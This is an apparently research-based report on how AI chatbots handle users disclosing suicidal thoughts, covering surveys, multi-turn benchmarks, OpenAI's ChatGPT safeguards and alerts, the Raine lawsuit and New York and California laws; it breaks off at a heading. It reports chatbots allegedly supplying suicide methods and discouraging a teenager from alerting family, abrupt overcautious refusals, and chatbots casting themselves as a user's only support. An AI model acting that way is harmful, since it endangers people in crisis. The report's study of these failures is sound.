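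The researchers then scored how strongly each person preferred the first three replies, which lead with resources or a handoff, to the last three, which keep the conversation going or tailor the help. The score is the average rank of the last three minus the average rank of the first three. It ranges from +3, if someone ranked all the resource and handoff replies at the top, to −3 for the reverse.

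| Participants | Average score | Average rank of resource and handoff replies | Average rank of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 | 2.85 | 4.15 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 | 3.23 | 3.77 |
| Two or more risk markers | +0.07 | 3.47 | 3.54 |

Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that people at higher risk, for whom clinical guidelines would most favour escalation, want it least. But two of the three replies in the score's first group only display crisis resources, and a helpline number involves another person only if the user calls it. The score therefore doesn't measure escalation alone, and its fall could mean that people at higher risk dislike being handed to a human, are tired of seeing helpline numbers, or both.

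On average, the highest-risk group was also roughly indifferent to these replies. An average near zero could mean that people had no strong view, or that some liked the replies and others disliked them about as much. The split over human handoff makes the second explanation plausible.

Who participants had in mind may also have affected the result. The question was about "someone", so participants who had never been suicidal were deciding what is best for a stranger, while those who had been could remember what they had wanted themselves. People often recommend more caution to others than they would accept, which could produce much the same gap even if both groups would want a chatbot to treat them the same way. What people prefer while calmly filling in a survey may also differ from what they want, or what would keep them safe, in a crisis.

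Participants wanted chatbots to notice a crisis, rating this 4.16 out of 5 for importance, slightly above emotional warmth (3.99) and below honesty about uncertainty and limitations (4.46). Of those who considered it very or extremely important to stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 61% said AI often or almost always helped them do so.

Respondents' wishes for privacy are harder to reconcile with escalation. Among the 93 people who answered about a chatbot that had promised them confidentiality, 69.9% thought chatbots should make such promises. A company that lets staff review conversations or alert a relative could not honestly allow its chatbot to promise confidentiality.

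### What happened after chatbots suggested other people

Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of participants. Of these participants, 80.3% said a chatbot should do this and 18.0% said it depended on the situation, according to the paper's detailed table. The main text reports that 97.9% endorsed it, apparently by counting most of those who said it depended.

Despite this approval, there was no detectable link between a chatbot suggesting professional support and the user contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), though a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible. Already being in therapy was the strongest predictor of contacting a professional (odds ratio 2.33). A chatbot's suggestion to seek professional help may change nothing for someone who already sees a therapist.

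When chatbots suggested a friend, relative or peer, participants were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). Contacting a professional was also more closely linked to these suggestions than to suggestions of professional help.

The users whom chatbots directed to friends may have differed to begin with from those directed to helplines, so the survey doesn't show that chatbots should suggest friends instead. Someone who mentions a supportive brother gives the chatbot a reason to suggest calling him, and might well have called him anyway. Someone who describes a suicide plan is more likely to get a helpline number, and may be less able to contact anyone. Researchers would need to randomize what the chatbot suggests to separate the effect of the suggestion from these differences.

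The poor result for professional referrals fits what Ajmani's respondents described. None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline after talking to AI in a crisis, even when the chatbot repeatedly referred them to one. One respondent was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep.

Simply suggesting that users call a friend might also fail some of them, because people who fear being a burden may have turned to the chatbot to avoid doing that. Varadarajan and colleagues propose that a chatbot could help the user choose someone they consider safe and draft a short message asking whether that person has time to talk. Asking first lets the friend say no, which may make the request feel like less of an imposition. Nobody has yet tested whether this approach would lead more people to send a message.

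## How chatbots reply when a user discloses suicidal thoughts

The people in Varadarajan's survey described chatbots' replies from memory. Researchers can also test chatbots directly by sending them messages that a distressed person might send and scoring the replies. In the newest tests, leading chatbots almost always refer users who openly mention suicide to outside help. They are much less consistent when users only hint at a problem or turn the help down.

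### Two opposite errors

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him write a letter ending his lease and mentions that he has barely slept for weeks. Later he asks for an advert to find his cat a new home, and then asks how his sister could take over his bank account. He may be moving abroad or preparing to die. A chatbot that just helps with each request and wishes him luck misses a possible disclosure. It could ask him where he is going.

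Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has been thinking about killing himself and has told nobody, because he could not bear his sister knowing. The chatbot replies that it cannot help with this and gives him a helpline number. The number could save his life. But he has just admitted what he is most ashamed of, and he may take the reply to mean that he should have kept it to himself. If he closes the chat without calling, he is as alone as before.

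A better reply would acknowledge what he said, ask whether he is in danger now, give him a helpline number, and ask what might make it hard to call. If a company makes its chatbot react to weaker hints, the chatbot will recognize more people who are thinking about suicide, but it will also send helpline numbers to more people who are not, such as someone who is only moving house.

### Early tests with single messages

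Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, tested language models for stigma. They gave the models descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, taken from an American survey on stigma, and asked questions such as whether they would work closely with the person. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did so 75% of the time. The models showed no stigma towards people with only everyday troubles. Chatbots don't have colleagues, so their answers to such questions may not predict how they treat a user who has schizophrenia.

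The team also wrote two messages for each of five symptoms and checked whether the replies were appropriate. Sixteen therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time, while GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time. The models replied appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model did so only about 45% of the time for delusions. One message hinted at suicide by combining bad news with a factual question that was dangerous in that context. GPT-4o suggested professional help but still answered the question. With so few messages, these percentages are weak evidence of how the models reply to suicidal disclosures in general.

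A team led by Ryan McBain at the RAND Corporation, an American research nonprofit, tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond to questions about suicide. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025), clinicians sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk, and the team asked each chatbot every question 100 times. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* identifies the versions as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

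The chatbots were most consistent on questions with very low or very high risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered very low-risk questions, such as those about regional suicide rates, and all three chatbots declined to answer very high-risk ones directly. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds* reports that ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions. Yet according to Euronews (2025), the chatbots only sometimes answered when asked how to help someone with suicidal thoughts, even though clinicians had rated that question medium-risk.

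Companies have since replaced all these models, so the scores do not describe today's chatbots. The RAND test measured whether a chatbot answered a question, not how it responds to someone who says they want to die.

### How researchers test a whole conversation

A single-message test cannot show whether a chatbot connects hints from different messages, or what it does after the user refuses a referral. To test this, researchers need to simulate a user over many turns. They can write every message in advance so that each chatbot gets the same words, but then the simulated user cannot respond to the chatbot's questions. Or they can have a second language model improvise the user's messages from a profile.

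*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test of the second kind, called VERA-MH. Clinicians wrote ten user profiles, each with one of four levels of suicide risk and a tendency to speak openly or vaguely. The researchers then ran 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) uses checklists to score chatbot replies in 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages and finalised a separate checklist for each conversation. Each item on a checklist has a weight from 1 to 20, and a reply's score is the total weight of the items it satisfies divided by the total weight of all the items. Suppose a checklist gives 20 points for asking about immediate danger, 15 for naming a crisis line, 10 for acknowledging shame and 5 for not lecturing. A reply that does everything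 except ask about danger scores 30 out of 50, or 60%.

Clinicians cannot read every reply, so language models do most of the scoring. In DistressBench, three models vote on each item. Their verdicts agreed with individual clinicians' somewhat more than the clinicians' agreed with one another's (0.73 versus 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Disagreement among clinicians matters more than the automation, because a model's scores can only be as sound as the standard used to produce them. In K-Bench, another test, pairs of clinicians agreed on the severity of a patient's suicide risk only 65.7% of the time.

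The scoring rules can also be lenient. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) counts a chatbot as recognising risk in a 20-turn conversation if it does so in at least 60% of the turns where risk is present. If ten turns contain risk, a chatbot can get partial credit for recognising it in one and partly recognising it in another. However, a chatbot that misses a turn about planning or attempting suicide cannot get more than partial credit.

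*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) gives the most favourable picture of current models. It tested 33 models in 125 configurations, with GPT-4o playing 200 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. The best configurations scored above 95 out of 100 for handling risk, and the worst scored 52. Nearly all did well on clinical judgement (average 99.8). They did worse at exploring the risk, such as asking how immediate it was and what might protect the patient (average 79.9, range 22.1 to 93.1).

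Vowels and colleagues argue that their simulated patients are realistic because their language resembles that of real people talking to a mental health chatbot. But the real conversations came from studies that excluded people at risk, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-4o, playing a patient, discloses suicidal thoughts as a real person would.

### Hints dropped in passing

K-Bench's patients talk about their mental health, whereas the man with the lease is asking for help with paperwork. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested a situation closer to his. They wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday matters such as cooking and replying to a friend, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In the depression version, the user mentions signs such as poor sleep, a lack of appetite and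 withdrawing from people, none of which amounts to a crisis on its own.

The researchers either put all five signs in the last message or spread them across the conversation, then scored the chatbot's last reply. Two mental health support workers had decided how strong that reply should be, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside and dealing with the user's safety first. The support workers expected almost the same response in both cases.

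| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least gently suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score in K-Bench, 98.96 out of 100, but met the support workers' standard in only 3% of conversations with scattered signs. This gap may exist because chatbots handle distress better when it is the subject of the conversation. Peart's team switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, but this probably does not explain the gap, since more reasoning did not improve the average score in K-Bench.

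GPT-5.5 responded to the user's distress more often than the 3% figure implies, since 71% of its replies suggested some support. These replies fell short because the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. By contrast, Grok 4.3 ignored the user's distress in 57% of its replies when the signs were spread out, compared with 1% when they came together.

The test may also overstate the effect of spreading out the signs. Peart and colleagues scored only the final reply, so a chatbot that had suggested seeing a doctor five turns earlier got no credit unless it did so again. The scripted user also never answers questions about how they are. A chatbot that asks, then drops the subject when the user replies with a question about pasta, may be respecting an apparent wish not to talk. The scoring also rewards strong intervention, but a user who mentions sleeping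 badly while asking for a recipe might feel rebuffed if the chatbot stopped helping and told them to call a service.

None of these scenarios included a suicidal statement, but Peart and colleagues cite an experiment on suicide risk by Liu and colleagues. In that experiment, three chatbots intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when the user's statements came in one prompt, but in 50.0% when the same statements came over five turns. The single prompt also told the chatbots to consider everything the user had said, which may explain part of the difference.

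### After an open disclosure

Current chatbots almost always recommend outside help when a user states suicidal thoughts openly. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, September 2026) tested 17 chatbots, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 2,550 scripted conversations. The users' opening statements ranged from a wish not to wake up to an intention to die that day. The chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of first replies and asked about the user's safety in 72.6%.

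The scripted user then turned down the help with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". If the chatbot recommended help again, the user refused again, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner, although in both Claude pairs the older version already persisted through close to zero refusals.

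A chatbot can stop recommending help and still check on the user's safety. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in every reply after a refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 2% of them. However, the sooner a chatbot stopped referring users to help, the more likely it was to present itself as their support (a correlation of −0.80). Someone trying to avoid other people may welcome that, but it could leave a suicidal person relying on a chatbot alone.

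The chatbots took some account of how serious the danger was. After the user changed the subject to medieval history, the chatbots brought up outside help again in 68.4% of conversations that began with an intention to die, compared with 40.0% of those that began with a passive wish to be dead.

DistressBench examines the quality of the help more closely, scoring 25 models against a weighted checklist. The best model satisfied 88.4% of the checklist and the median model 71.4%. Models were good at avoiding harmful content and moralising, but the median model satisfied only 46.0% of the criteria for de-escalation, or calming the crisis. Even when a model had clearly recognised the crisis, it missed at least one of the clinicians' recommended steps towards help in 35.3% of conversations, usually because its guidance was generic or incomplete. In a sample of 200 such conversations, models still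 offered some route to another person in 94.5%.

These scores partly reflect length, because longer replies have more chances to satisfy an item. Rein and colleagues found that adjusting for length moved the top model to seventh. That model's median reply was about 700 words, which someone in distress may not want to read.

Scores were also lower for conversations of several turns than for single messages (68.5% against 74.2%), but the longer conversations may have been harder. Rein and colleagues tried to measure whether replies got worse from one turn to the next, but gave up because clinicians' ratings of individual turns agreed little better than chance.

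Outright refusals still occur, mainly in smaller or older models. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models real social media posts about suicide and self-harm. They counted a referral as a refusal only if it replaced a proper response to the post. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini refused 20.9% to 28.4% of the time, depending on the set of posts, while five of the eight models rarely refused. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer. Instructions written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies. Safeguards therefore need to guide a model's response to a crisis as well as detect the crisis.

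One model in DistressBench returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user's distress was escalating but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that rewards refusal would count all of these empty replies as successes.

In all these tests, as in most others of their kind, the researchers mainly reached the models through programming interfaces. The ChatGPT or Claude app may add its own instructions, filters and crisis messages, so a user could get a better or worse reply than the researchers did. OpenAI also publishes scores from testing its own models, but these are no substitute for outside tests.

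### When a referral feels like rejection

Whether a referral counts as an error depends partly on how the user takes it, which checklists do not measure. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They counted changing the subject as a refusal, as well as declining to answer.

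Users described a refusal as a break in a relationship that had felt supportive. One felt ashamed the first time, as if they had said something inappropriate. Another felt he was "losing a friend". When a third mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he aged, the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He found this "infantilizing" because he already knew he could see one.

The professionals mostly favoured referring people in crisis to a human, because they could not predict how a user would interpret any other reply. But one thought that giving only a crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Another expected that someone who already felt hopeless would conclude that even the AI did not want to help.

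Some referrals seem to work even when they hurt the user. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. But a referral can also point users to a service they consider a threat. Another user avoided the American crisis line 988 because she feared it would trace her location or that police would turn up at her door.

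The study shows how refusals can hurt users, but not how often they do. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support, and many of the refusals they described had nothing to do with suicide. The examples the researchers showed participants also came largely from online complaints. Users rated these refusals slightly less helpful than the professionals did (3.64 against 4.07 on a seven-point scale), but the groups were too small to conclude much from that difference. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that abrupt refusals cause psychological harm that could itself increase the risk of physical harm. This is plausible, but these interviews cannot confirm it.

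A cold referral is likely to be worse for someone who chose a chatbot to avoid judgment. They may be watching for disapproval and see it in a sudden change to stock phrases. The referral also sends them to the kind of listener they were avoiding. If they have told nobody else and lose trust in the chatbot, they may have nowhere else to go, whereas a user with a supportive partner might just find the same reply annoying.

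There is little evidence that people who fear judgment trust a chatbot less after it refers them elsewhere. One man said he could be more honest with a chatbot because he did not have to think about what somebody else would think. After it refused him and told him to see a doctor, he no longer felt that it was on his side, and he wondered what would happen to the information. His reaction fits the prediction, but it is a single case. People in Raimi's experiments were less willing to confide in a chatbot that seemed judgmental, and higher-risk users in Varadarajan's survey were less keen on crisis resources and handoffs, but neither study tested how people who fear judgment react to a referral.

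Nobody has yet run a study that measures how much judgment people expect, randomly varies the wording of a referral, and tracks who keeps talking or seeks help. The people who most fear judgment might welcome a helpline, since a stranger who doesn't know their name is easier to talk to than a relative. Even if they react more badly to a referral than others do, missing a disclosure can still be a worse error than making someone feel rejected, because a person who feels rejected at least has the helpline's number.

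Chatbots can give a crisis line's number and still keep the user's trust. One clinician in Tang's study suggested asking which of two crisis services the user would be more likely to contact, which gives the user some control. A chatbot could also ask what is stopping the user from seeking help, since fear of the police calls for a different answer from fear of being a burden. In the conversations that Nepal and colleagues ran, 8,818 replies urged the user to seek outside help after a refusal, and only 173 of them asked what stood in the way.

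## OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT users in crisis

When a user discloses suicidal thoughts, the company behind a chatbot can, besides changing the chatbot's reply, switch the user to another model, show a helpline number, have an employee read the conversation or alert a relative. OpenAI has described its measures for ChatGPT in posts and help pages since August 2025, and lawsuits against the company have made further details public.

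### What the 0.15% estimate counts

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That would be 1.35 million people a week, based on the 900 million weekly users the company reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

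OpenAI produced these figures by writing detailed guides to what counts as a sign of risk, asking outside clinicians to review its definitions, and looking for those signs in real conversations. It calls the result an initial analysis that may change materially. It also acknowledges that any system that catches a useful share of these conversations will flag some others by mistake, but it does not publish how often its system misses conversations or flags them wrongly.

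The estimate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out people who merely hint at suicide and anyone who never mentions it to ChatGPT. It probably also leaves out many who wish they were dead but have no plan. OpenAI also reports that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This figure includes hints, but it is a share of messages, not people.

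A weekly figure is also a poor measure of how many people are affected over a longer period. In a fixed group of users, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people disclosed every week, to 7.8%, if nobody disclosed in more than one week. The estimate is based on what people typed, which is a poor guide to how many were in immediate danger.

### Detection and changed replies

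OpenAI looks for risk using classifiers, which sort text into categories, along with reasoning models and blocklists (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). It has also added "safety summaries", which let ChatGPT consider warning signs from earlier chats when it replies. Mental health professionals helped decide when ChatGPT should create a summary and how long to keep using it.

OpenAI's most basic safeguard is to change what ChatGPT writes. Since early 2023, the company has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Separate software blocks replies that break these rules, and it is stricter for minors and logged-out users. Neither safeguard involves telling anyone else what the user disclosed, and the user sees only the reply.

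OpenAI has published more results for this safeguard than for any other. It estimates that an October 2025 update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in actual use. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, automated scoring rated 91% of the new version's replies as satisfactory, up from 77%. Clinicians who rated 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new version than from the older GPT-4o. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a technical report on the same update, gives a smaller improvement, from 0.874 to 0.933 out of 1, on a test of replies to users who express an intention to harm themselves.

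OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the test conversations and ran the scoring, so these figures mainly show that the model moved closer to what the company wanted. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the topics they rated. OpenAI did not publish the starting point for the 65% reduction, so it could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, which would affect very different numbers of people. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest.

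In outside tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did far better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at noticing the scattered signs of distress in Peart's experiment, but GPT-5.5 ranked first in K-Bench, where the simulated patients talked openly about their mental health. Neither test covered the crisis messages and alerts that the companies may add in their apps.

### Another model or a helpline

In September 2025 OpenAI began switching some ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that signs of acute distress trigger the switch and that, according to OpenAI, reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently. No other person learns of the disclosure through the switch. When OpenAI described the switch again in October, it did not mention telling users about it and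 gave no separate results for it. A user who has confided in one model for weeks might notice a change of tone without knowing why.

Helpline referrals are the most visible safeguard. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer users who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an international directory elsewhere. No one else finds out about the referral unless the user acts on it. OpenAI has since added more links to crisis services, but its announcements do not include figures on how many people contact those services.

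### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI has two features that can notify someone else of a user's distress. It introduced alerts to parents in September 2025 and a similar feature for adults, Trusted Contact, in May 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

| | Parental alerts | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
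| **Who is covered** | Teenagers who have linked their account to a parent's | Adults who have chosen another adult, who must accept within a week |
| **What triggers an alert** | Reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or possible signs of disordered eating, or OpenAI closes the account over violence | Software and then reviewers judge that talk of suicide may signal a serious safety concern |
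| **What the other person learns** | The type of concern, without a transcript | That suicide came up in a concerning way, without a transcript |
| **What the user is told at the time** | The help page mentions no warning to the teenager | ChatGPT warns that it may notify the contact |
| **How to leave** | Either person can unlink the accounts, but the parent is told if the teenager does so | Either person can withdraw at any time |

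Trusted Contact gives the user more control. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says the warning includes suggestions for starting a conversation, so the user can speak to the contact first. The company aims to review each case in under an hour. It also promises that reviewers will not see a conversation for this purpose unless the user receives a warning.

In OpenAI's sample message, the contact doesn't see the transcript but does read that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". For someone who has told nobody, that may be everything they wanted to keep private, so leaving out the transcript protects less than it may seem to.

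Teenagers have less say, because their parents receive alerts by default once the accounts are linked. If a teenager unlinks them during a crisis, the parent will be notified of the unlinking instead. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that some alerts would be false alarms, but thought it better to alert a parent than to stay silent.

OpenAI describes how both features work but doesn't report how many alerts it sends, how many are mistaken, or whether the people alerted manage to help.

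### Human reviewers and the police

The reviewers behind these alerts are the first people to learn of a disclosure. OpenAI also uses human reviewers to investigate possible violence, and says they consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, under confidentiality rules that limit their access. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police.

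In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach the parents. Its October 2026 help page on parental controls tells parents to call emergency services themselves and does not mention OpenAI doing so. OpenAI's posts also do not describe alerting anyone when an adult at risk has not named a trusted contact and does not threaten anyone else.

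People other than reviewers may also read a chat. OpenAI can use teenagers' conversations to improve its models unless a parent turns that setting off. Conversations can also become evidence in court, as Adam Raine's did after his death.

### The Raine case and later lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, he was using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and within a few months he was telling it about his anxiety and then about suicide. Like the woman with panic attacks in the earlier example, he had not gone to it for support.

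The lawyers allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a note. They also say that when he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. If so, it discouraged him from letting his family know when he wanted them to know.

They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but OpenAI never stopped a conversation. But the software rated the last photograph he sent, which showed his preparations, at 0% for self-harm risk, according to the lawyers.

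Edelson PC also alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's flat refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to quit the conversation. The lawyers treat the old refusal as a protection that the company gave up. But the users and clinicians Tang and colleagues interviewed thought that abrupt refusals could do harm too, so continuing the conversation was not necessarily a mistake. The more serious allegations concern what ChatGPT wrote in those conversations and the lack of any response to the flags.

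OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. The company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's account, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

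Even if ChatGPT referred him to help 100 times, it could still have given him dangerous replies. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so ChatGPT may suggest a hotline at first but give replies that violate its safeguards many messages later. The family's lawyers cite OpenAI's own tests of how GPT-4o handles requests for self-harm instructions, in which it scored 100% in single-message tests but 73.5% in tests with longer conversations.

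The dispute has also made some of the chats public. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says it gave the court the transcripts under seal, and that the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

A California court has combined the Raine case with similar ones. In August 2026 the combined case was still at an early stage, with the judge approving a team of lawyers to lead it for the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. More suits have followed:

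- **A daughter's death.** CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers a suit by a mother who blames the chatbot's design.
- **A 15-year-old's death.** Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, says that Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems. It alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. Software that looks for explicit plans might find little to flag in conversations like that.
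- **State governments.** Florida sued in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by disputing OpenAI's page about parental controls. Eight more states sued in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe their main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents.

### Why most alarms could be false

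In hindsight, the 377 flagged messages may have been reason enough for OpenAI to alert somebody. But a company has to set one rule for all its users, and most of them are not suicidal.

A hypothetical detector checks a million users in one week. If OpenAI's estimate is correct, 1,500 of them (0.15%) have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The detector flags 95% of those people (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity).

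| Hypothetical week | Explicit signs | No explicit signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| No alarm | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 alarms, about one in eight, are correct. The detector is wrong about 1% of the people without explicit signs, but there are so many of them that they produce most of the alarms. A false alarm might come from a novelist planning a scene or a student worried about a friend. Even a correct alarm means only that the person showed explicit signs, not that they were about to attempt suicide.

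The error rates in this example are invented, and OpenAI's real ones may be much better. If its 0.15% figure is simply the share of users its system flagged, the system wrongly flagged at most about 0.15% of users, well below the example's 1%.

An alarm that is correct one time in eight may be accurate enough for showing a helpline number, because the number could save that one person's life. The other seven may be annoyed or feel that the chatbot has stopped listening, but they can ignore the message, and nobody else knows about it.

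If the same alarms went straight to parents, then for every family alerted to a real disclosure, seven would be alerted to a suicide risk that the conversation did not show. Some of the teenagers in those seven families would have to explain what they had been writing about, which might be a short story or something else they wanted to keep private, such as their sexuality. Parents who received a false alarm might also take the next alert less seriously.

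If OpenAI made the detector stricter, with 99.9% specificity and 80% sensitivity, more than half of the alarms would be correct, but the detector would miss 300 people instead of 75. A low threshold therefore makes sense for showing a helpline, and a higher one for sending an alert.

Human review is another way to reduce false alerts. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct alarms and dismissed 90% of the false ones, they would send about 2,280 alerts to families, of which 56% would be right. But the reviewers, who are strangers to the users, would first have to read conversations from nearly 10,000 people who had shown no explicit signs.

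Across 900 million users, the hypothetical detector would raise about 10.3 million alarms a week. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take more than 21,000 full-time employees. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so it presumably sends them only a small fraction of what its software flags. Limiting alerts to people who have linked a parent or named a contact also keeps the number of reviews down.

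### Whether escalation would make users say less

Escalation (bringing in another person) could save someone who will not ask for help. Nobody in Ajmani's survey reported calling a helpline, but a friend who receives an alert can call without being asked. This might particularly help people who stay silent for fear of being a burden. Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, argues in OpenAI's announcement that choosing a trusted person in advance can make it easier to reach out later. A mistaken alert can do lasting damage to a relationship, but that is usually less serious than a death that someone might have prevented.

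The main objection to escalation is that it lets another person see what users may have disclosed only because nobody else would see it. In the 2014 USC experiment, even a stranger with no power over participants made them more guarded. If escalation makes users keep quiet, it could help those it identifies and still leave more people with nobody to tell. Some might move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

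Alerts may also miss the people with the least support. Participants in Varadarajan's survey who had no one they trusted to talk to might struggle to name a trusted contact. If a teenager's distress comes from a parent, alerting that parent could make things worse.

Most of the evidence that users would withhold their problems is indirect. Many of the therapy clients in Blanchard and Farber's study held back for fear of hospitalisation, and a chatbot that could call the police might provoke the same fear. Futurism reported anger online at OpenAI's police referrals over threats to others, and raised the worry that pranksters could use them to send police to someone else's home. This anger does not show that users have changed what they type, and many may never have heard of the policy.

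Trusted Contact warns users when an alert becomes possible, so OpenAI could check whether they then stop writing, take back what they said, or avoid the subject in later weeks. It could compare people whose conversations scored just high enough to trigger the warning with people who scored just below. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so any difference in what they disclosed afterwards would probably be due to the warning. This comparison would leave out people who never enrolled or had already decided to say nothing.

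Such a study would have to look for hints as well as open statements. Users who learn that certain words bring in a reviewer may avoid them, and chatbots are worse at recognising distress when people only hint at it. OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers only explicit signs, so it would fall if users became more guarded, even if just as many were thinking about suicide.

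## What California and New York require of companion chatbots

OpenAI adopted most of its safeguards voluntarily, but New York and California now require companies to respond when a user mentions suicide to a "companion chatbot". This is roughly a chatbot that can keep up a relationship with its user. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, and California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026.

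| | California, SB 243 | New York, 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| **Suicide protocol** | Prevent suicide and self-harm content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer users to a crisis service |
| **Reminder that it is an AI** | Required if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | Required for everyone, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours |
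| **Minors** | If the company knows the user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break every three hours and limit sexual content | No separate rules |
| **Reporting** | Yearly from July 2027 | None |
| **Enforcement** | Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

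### Whether the laws cover ChatGPT

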